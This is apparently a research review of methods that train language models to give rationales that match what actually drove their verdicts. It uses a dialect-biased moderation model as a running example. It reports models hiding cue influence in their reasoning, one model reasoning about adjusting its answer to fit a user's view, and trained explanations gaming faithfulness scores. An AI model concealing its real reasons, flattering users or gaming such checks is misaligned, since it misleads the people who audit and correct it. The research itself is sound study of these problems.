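Preference tuning requires only a way to rank two rationales, so a developer can rank them by how well they match the model's behaviour instead of asking readers to rank them. Several research groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, and measured faithfulness rose in most of their experiments. The strength of this evidence depends on which signal they trained on and whether they also tested with a different one.

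### Rewarding rationales that predict verdicts on edited inputs

Hase and Potts train a model to write reasoning from which a simulator can predict its answer to an edited question. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), has five steps:

1. **Make pairs of questions.** In the cue version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the edited question leaves it out. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
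2. **Run the model on both questions,** and save its reasoning and answers.
3. **Ask the simulator to predict the answer to the edited question.** It does this once from the original answer alone and once with the reasoning as well. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction that uses it is right.
4. **Rewrite unfaithful reasoning.** An untrained copy of the model tries up to ten times to produce a version that makes the simulator right. If a cue changed the answer, the rewrite says so outright.
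5. **Train the model** to make faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely. Examples get extra weight if the reasoning corrected or spoiled the simulator's prediction.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for up to six rounds.

In one question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. That opinion changed gpt-oss-120b's answer from "yes" to "no". Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned the opinion and then described taking a doughnut as a minor matter. After training, the reasoning described the act as inconsiderate but included a plan to adjust the response to fit the user's view, and the model answered "no". Only the later reasoning presents the opinion as the reason for the answer.

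Hase and Potts tested gpt-oss-120b on two-option questions about sentence pairs, ethics and law. On questions with cues, CST raised the balanced score (the geometric mean of the hit rate and the correct-silence rate) by 31 to 48 points on the four datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gain was about 35 points. Predictions from the answers alone hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning. For a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt described the test in detail and raised the score by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST.

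The general version gained only about 2 points of simulator accuracy, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU. Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why: when they put the cue only in the edited question, the model had to guess which cue to discuss, and it often guessed wrong. A model can learn to report the influence of something in its input, but it can't anticipate every change a tester might make. Dialect is the easier case because the word "finna" is already in the Eastside post.

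CST also failed on *dissuading* cues, which give evidence against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. For the Qwen model, the balanced score rose from 34% to 72% on persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% on dissuading ones. Hase and Potts had trained the model on those same dissuading cues, and it fitted the training examples perfectly. A moderation model might similarly learn to report a word that raised the hate score but not a note, such as "this is not hate speech", that lowered it.

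Unlike Ferreira and colleagues' repaired reward, CST does not discourage the model from using a cue. After CST, the moderation model could keep flagging posts because of "finna" as long as its rationales cited the word as a reason. The developer would then know about the bias but still have to fix it.

### Rewarding mentions that match influence

Cheah and colleagues use a simpler reward with no simulator. They insert a word or an opinion into the input, and the model gives its verdict and then an explanation. The explanation earns one point if it mentions an insertion that changed the verdict or leaves out one that didn't, and zero otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data change the verdict, so a model that always mentions them, or never does, earns the point only about half the time. They train the model with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning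 that samples several outputs for each prompt, here 16, and favours those that score above the group's average.

The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models on e-SNLI and on questions about everyday social situations. The table gives phi-CCT, the correlation between flips and mentions, before and after training. The new datasets were ComVE and StrategyQA.

| Insertion | Model | Held-out examples, same datasets | New datasets |
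|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

The opinions came from a short list of templates, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", so a model could do well by learning to report a few phrases. Random words vary much more and are closer to the problem of dialect, but with them the skill barely transferred to the new datasets.

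Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their verdict. The models got better at this on familiar kinds of question, but their written explanations still didn't mention the insertion. Models seem to need separate training to recognise an influence when asked about it and to mention it in their explanations.

An explanation could be rewarded for mentioning an inserted word without explaining the verdict. In one question, Remy was in a hurry to give directions, and one option was to give them "in an tutorially organized fashion". Inserting "tutorially" changed the verdict from that option to making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model's explanation was that Remy would want to be quick, "without needing to make sure the directions were accurate" or giving them in a tutorially organised fashion. The explanation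 earned the full point for using the word, although it argued against the model's own verdict and never said that the word had affected it.

### Explaining a model that doesn't change

*RewardExplainer* trains a separate explainer for a frozen reward model, so any improvement must come from the explanations. Given two responses, the explainer proposes features that may explain why the reward model scored one higher, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. A language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal. DPO then trains the explainer to propose features that pass.

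The researchers tested three explainers on each of three reward models, using 300 new pairs of responses for each and three proposed features per pair. Before DPO, the explainers had only imitated GPT-4o's proposals, and 25% to 40% of their features passed. DPO raised the pass rate in all nine combinations, to between 38% and 48%. GPT-4o's own proposals passed at a rate of 35% to 38%. A different language model made the edits for the final test, so the explainers can't have succeeded just by learning the training editor's habits.

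The researchers then used the explanations to identify six superficial preferences, including those for padding and polished language, and trained the reward models to resist them. Scores on a reward-hacking benchmark rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points, compared with 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The margins are modest, but they show that someone could use the explanations to change a model in the intended direction, which a faithfulness score can't show.

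### Rewarding explanations that let others predict verdicts

In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (2026), Malladi and Srivastava introduced OPeX, an 8-billion-parameter model that explains how another model classifies inputs. They trained it with GRPO on two measures. *Recoverability* is how well an explanation reproduces the classifier's predictions on examples the explainer has seen, and *simulatability* is how well it predicts the classifier's behaviour on new ones. Across text and structured data, OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, and outperformed GPT-4o, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and explanations written by people.

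Simulatability is the more demanding measure, because an explanation might reproduce known predictions just by revealing them. Hase and colleagues had to penalise such leakage when they trained a classifier and its simulator together. Malladi and Srivastava also tested OPeX with people, who classified 15% more accurately with its explanations than with competing ones. This is encouraging because GPT-4's explanations had hardly helped Hong and Roth's participants.

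*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that language-model simulators can make predictions without using the explanations they are given. A reward that depends on such a simulator may therefore reward a rationale for a prediction it did not contribute to. CST helps control for this by comparing the simulator's predictions with those made from the answer alone.

### Rewarding support for the stated verdict

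Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation makes the model more inclined towards the verdict it accompanies. Their measure, PEX consistency (short for "prediction–explanation"), is

PEX = log [P(v | x, r) / P(¬v | x, r)] − log [P(v | x) / P(¬v | x)],

where ¬v is the opposite verdict. The score is positive if adding the rationale r to the input x raises the model's odds of v, and negative if it lowers them. The aim is to catch explanations that fit both labels, as when GPT-4 cited a hotel review's positive language as evidence that the review was genuine and also as evidence that it was fake.

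Mistral, Llama 2 and Yi-1.5 were fine-tuned to detect fake hotel and product reviews, and between 62% and 86% of their explanations had negative PEX scores. But the score also depends on how confident the model was before it read the explanation. If a classifier is 99% sure of a verdict from the review alone and 95% sure after reading the explanation too, PEX is −1.65, although the model still strongly favours the same verdict. Some of the negative scores may therefore have arisen because the classifiers were very confident and had never been trained on reviews with explanations attached.

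Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations per review and paired high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones for DPO. Average PEX rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points across the three models and two datasets, but it stayed below zero for Mistral on hotel reviews.

PEX measures label consistency, which a made-up reason can satisfy. Suppose the moderation model gives the Eastside post a 0.62 probability of being hateful, and then reads each of three rationales:

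| Rationale | Probability of "hateful" after reading it | PEX |
|---|---|---|
| "The post demeans a group of people." | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| "The post uses degrading imagery to strip a religious minority of its dignity." | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| "The word 'finna' raised the hate score." | 0.55 | −0.3 |

DPO on these scores would train the model to invent a religious minority in its rationales and to stop mentioning "finna". PEX measures how reading the rationale affects the model's verdict, which may have little to do with what originally produced that verdict.

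Zhao and Daumé therefore ran a separate test. They gave a student model 10 or 20 reviews with the classifier's verdicts and explanations, then asked it to predict the verdicts on new reviews without explanations. Students that learned from the DPO-trained explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher than those that learned from the original ones. This is better evidence than a rise in PEX, because the training didn't target the students' scores. It still doesn't show what caused the verdicts. The classifiers were right over 90% of the time, so an explanation that taught a student to recognise fake reviews would also help it predict the classifier's verdicts.

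### Rewarding attention to the same words

Admoni and colleagues took their training pairs from their own dataset, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which scores five explanations for each answer by whether the same input words mattered for the answer and the explanation. DPO raised the Llama models' average scores under LIME by only two or three points when the tuned models also chose the answers. The score for the worst of the five explanations improved most, rising from 5.0 to 7.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on commonsense questions, but the corresponding score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose only from 10.83 to 10.87.

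Selecting the highest-scoring explanation, without training, raised the score more than training did. The best of the untuned Llama's five explanations averaged 31.3 on the commonsense questions, compared with 18.2 for all five. Part of that gap is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Scoring every explanation also takes a lot of computation, but a developer who needs faithful rationales for a few hundred disputed posts could try selection before retraining anything.

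The Llama models also scored higher on two new datasets when they explained their own answers, with relative gains of 9.5% to 14.3%. Their accuracy on the new datasets sometimes fell, in one case from 81.3% to 77.7% after the larger model had trained on commonsense questions. On the datasets used for training, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built the right answer from the model's behaviour instead of ranking the explanations it had written. They hid each word of an input in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's verdict, and trained the model to name that word. A comparison model trained only on correct labels. The table shows how often hiding the named word changed the verdict, for the 7- and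 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an older model built on Llama 2:

| Task | Model | Before | Trained on correct labels | Trained on explanations | Accuracy after training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 7B | 12.0% | 12.6% | 30.0% | 73.7% → 80.4% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 13B | 14.0% | 14.1% | 25.5% | 71.2% → 78.8% |
| SNLI | 7B | 19.9% | 16.1% | 45.7% | 76.0% → 68.5% |
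| SNLI | 13B | 17.7% | 18.2% | 29.9% | 81.4% → 65.3% |
| News topics | 7B | 24.8% | 12.7% | 19.9% | 75.0% → 53.2% |
| News topics | 13B | 18.5% | 9.9% | 28.1% | 81.5% → 59.7% |

Training on correct labels raised accuracy to about 90% on every task but did little to improve the explanations, and made them worse on news topics. Training on explanations improved them in five of the six cases. On tweets, the trained models came close to the method's limit, because hiding even the most influential word changed only about a third of the verdicts.

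Accuracy on news topics fell by more than 20 points, although Doi and colleagues say that accuracy did not drop significantly. The fall also makes the faithfulness results harder to interpret, because a classifier whose confidence has fallen may change its verdicts more often whichever word a tester hides. Hiding a random word as well would show how much of the improvement in faithfulness is real.

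Doi and colleagues improved their results by training the model to imitate targets, whereas imitating selected explanations had made Admoni and colleagues' scores worse. One possible reason is that Doi and colleagues computed each target from the model's behaviour, so a single word carried the whole training signal. Admoni and colleagues' models had to imitate entire paragraphs, and most of the wording had nothing to do with why those paragraphs scored well.

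### GRPO or DPO?

DPO usually trains on pairs collected in advance, which go out of date as the model changes. GRPO scores new outputs throughout training, which suits a reward that depends on the model's current behaviour. The benefit is only partial if the developer doesn't also update the other data the reward uses. For example, Cheah and colleagues sampled new explanations but kept the starting model's record of which insertions mattered.

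Mohammadi, Kozak and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found that, for the largest model, GRPO scored 56.4% higher than DPO on a faithfulness measure based on textual entailment and 29.9% higher with a language model as judge. In the smaller models, DPO gave steadier gains than GRPO. Both measures can give high scores to a rationale that leaves out a cue, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method would make the moderation model mention dialect.

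For cues, rewriting may matter more than the choice of algorithm. In Hase and Potts's comparison, CST with rewritten reasoning reached a balanced score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took over ten. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept it about the same length. If a model never mentions dialect in its sampled reasoning, reinforcement learning without rewriting has no such mentions to reward.

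### When the test becomes the target

Once a developer trains on a faithfulness test, a good score is weaker evidence that the model's rationales are faithful. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper had near-perfect deletion scores without better explanations, and the explanation about Remy got full marks for a stray word. Neither result required an intention to cheat. Training favours whatever raises the score, and accurately reporting the model's reasons is only one way to raise it.

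The score can also rise because the verdicts change. In CST, reasoning mostly corrects the simulator when a cue has changed the answer, so giving those examples extra weight also trains the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts noticed this and chose a weight that kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models. A developer should record how often cues flip verdicts before and after training, because training could increase a model's dialect bias even if its rationales describe that bias accurately.

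The easiest safeguard is to hold some cues out of training, and there is good evidence that CST also works on those cues. On six held-out cues, the largest Qwen model's balanced score rose from 35% to 70%. New tasks are a harder test. After training on MMLU, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, improved from 55% to 90% on science questions, from 36% to 64% on ethics and from 25% to 72% on medical exams, although the researchers inserted similar cues in all of them.

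Results are much weaker when the test itself is of a different type:

| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CST with cues | CST with general edits, and the reverse | No transfer |
| phi-CCT with opinions | phi-CCT with random words | Llama 0.05 → 0.18, Qwen unchanged |
| phi-CCT with random words | phi-CCT with opinions | Almost no change on the same datasets |
| Agreement under LIME | Agreement under other attribution methods, and the reverse | Little or no transfer |
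| PEX | Student model's predictions | 1.5 to 9.7 points better |
| Naming an influential word | Hiding or replacing a word | Often better on the same task |

Admoni and colleagues argue that their models did not exploit quirks of LIME, because cosine similarity, a second way of comparing the scores, also improved. But both comparisons use the same LIME scores, so any quirks would affect both. The lack of transfer doesn't prove that the models exploited quirks either, because LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients disagreed about the best explanation before any training, so a model could improve by one standard without improving by the other. The safest reading is that these methods teach a model to report particular kinds of influence, and that a developer can't assume it will report others.

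For the moderation model, she could train on swaps of some dialect words and hold out the rest, along with posts from another platform. She should also hold out one whole type of test, such as rewriting entire posts in Standard English or asking people to predict the verdicts on edited posts. Nobody has tried all of these checks on a moderation model, but the failures in the table are a good reason to include the last one.

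Verdict accuracy and false admissions need to be checked together. CST changed accuracy by no more than one or two points in most cases, while Doi and colleagues' models lost far more, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure it. False admissions can also mislead people outside the experiment. If a rationale attributes the verdict to dialect when the taunt alone was enough to produce it, the author may appeal on grounds that don't apply, and an auditor may report a bias that doesn't exist.

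### Adding style back in

A rationale can pass every behavioural test and still be hard to read, like the note "taunt at fans, plus 'finna', both push score up". A developer will probably want to keep some form of quality reward. The obvious approach is to add a bonus for passing the behavioural check, but a small bonus may not be enough. Take the two rationales from the earlier calculation with β = 0.2, where the true one cites "finna" and starts with a probability of 0.70, and the false one blames the taunt alone:

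| Reward | True rationale | False rationale | Final probability of the true rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Quality plus 0.3 for passing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Quality if it passes, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.95 |

With the small bonus, training still makes the true rationale less likely than it was at the start. The reward in the last row counts style only for rationales that pass. Many reward models give negative scores, so a failing rationale with a score of 0 could beat a passing one. The score for failure therefore has to be lower than any score a passing rationale can get.

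With DPO, she can apply the same rule when she builds the pairs:

- If only one rationale passes, it is the chosen one, whatever the raters think.
- If both pass, the raters choose.
- If both fail, she discards the pair or has a model rewrite one of them until it passes, as in CST.

No published experiment has tested this proposed combination. The closest evidence is Ferreira and colleagues' repaired reward, which had mixed results. CST supports the behavioural half of the proposal but does not include a quality reward.

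Among rationales that pass the check, raters may still prefer those that mention dialect in a subordinate clause and focus on the taunt. If the check only looks for the word, training could gradually make the mention so slight that no reader would notice it. The check should therefore require the rationale to present dialect as a factor in the verdict, and people should read a sample after each round of training. The check also covers only the features that someone thought to edit. If the moderation model also reacts to the name "Eastside", and nobody has tried replacing it with another name, a polished rationale that omits it will pass.
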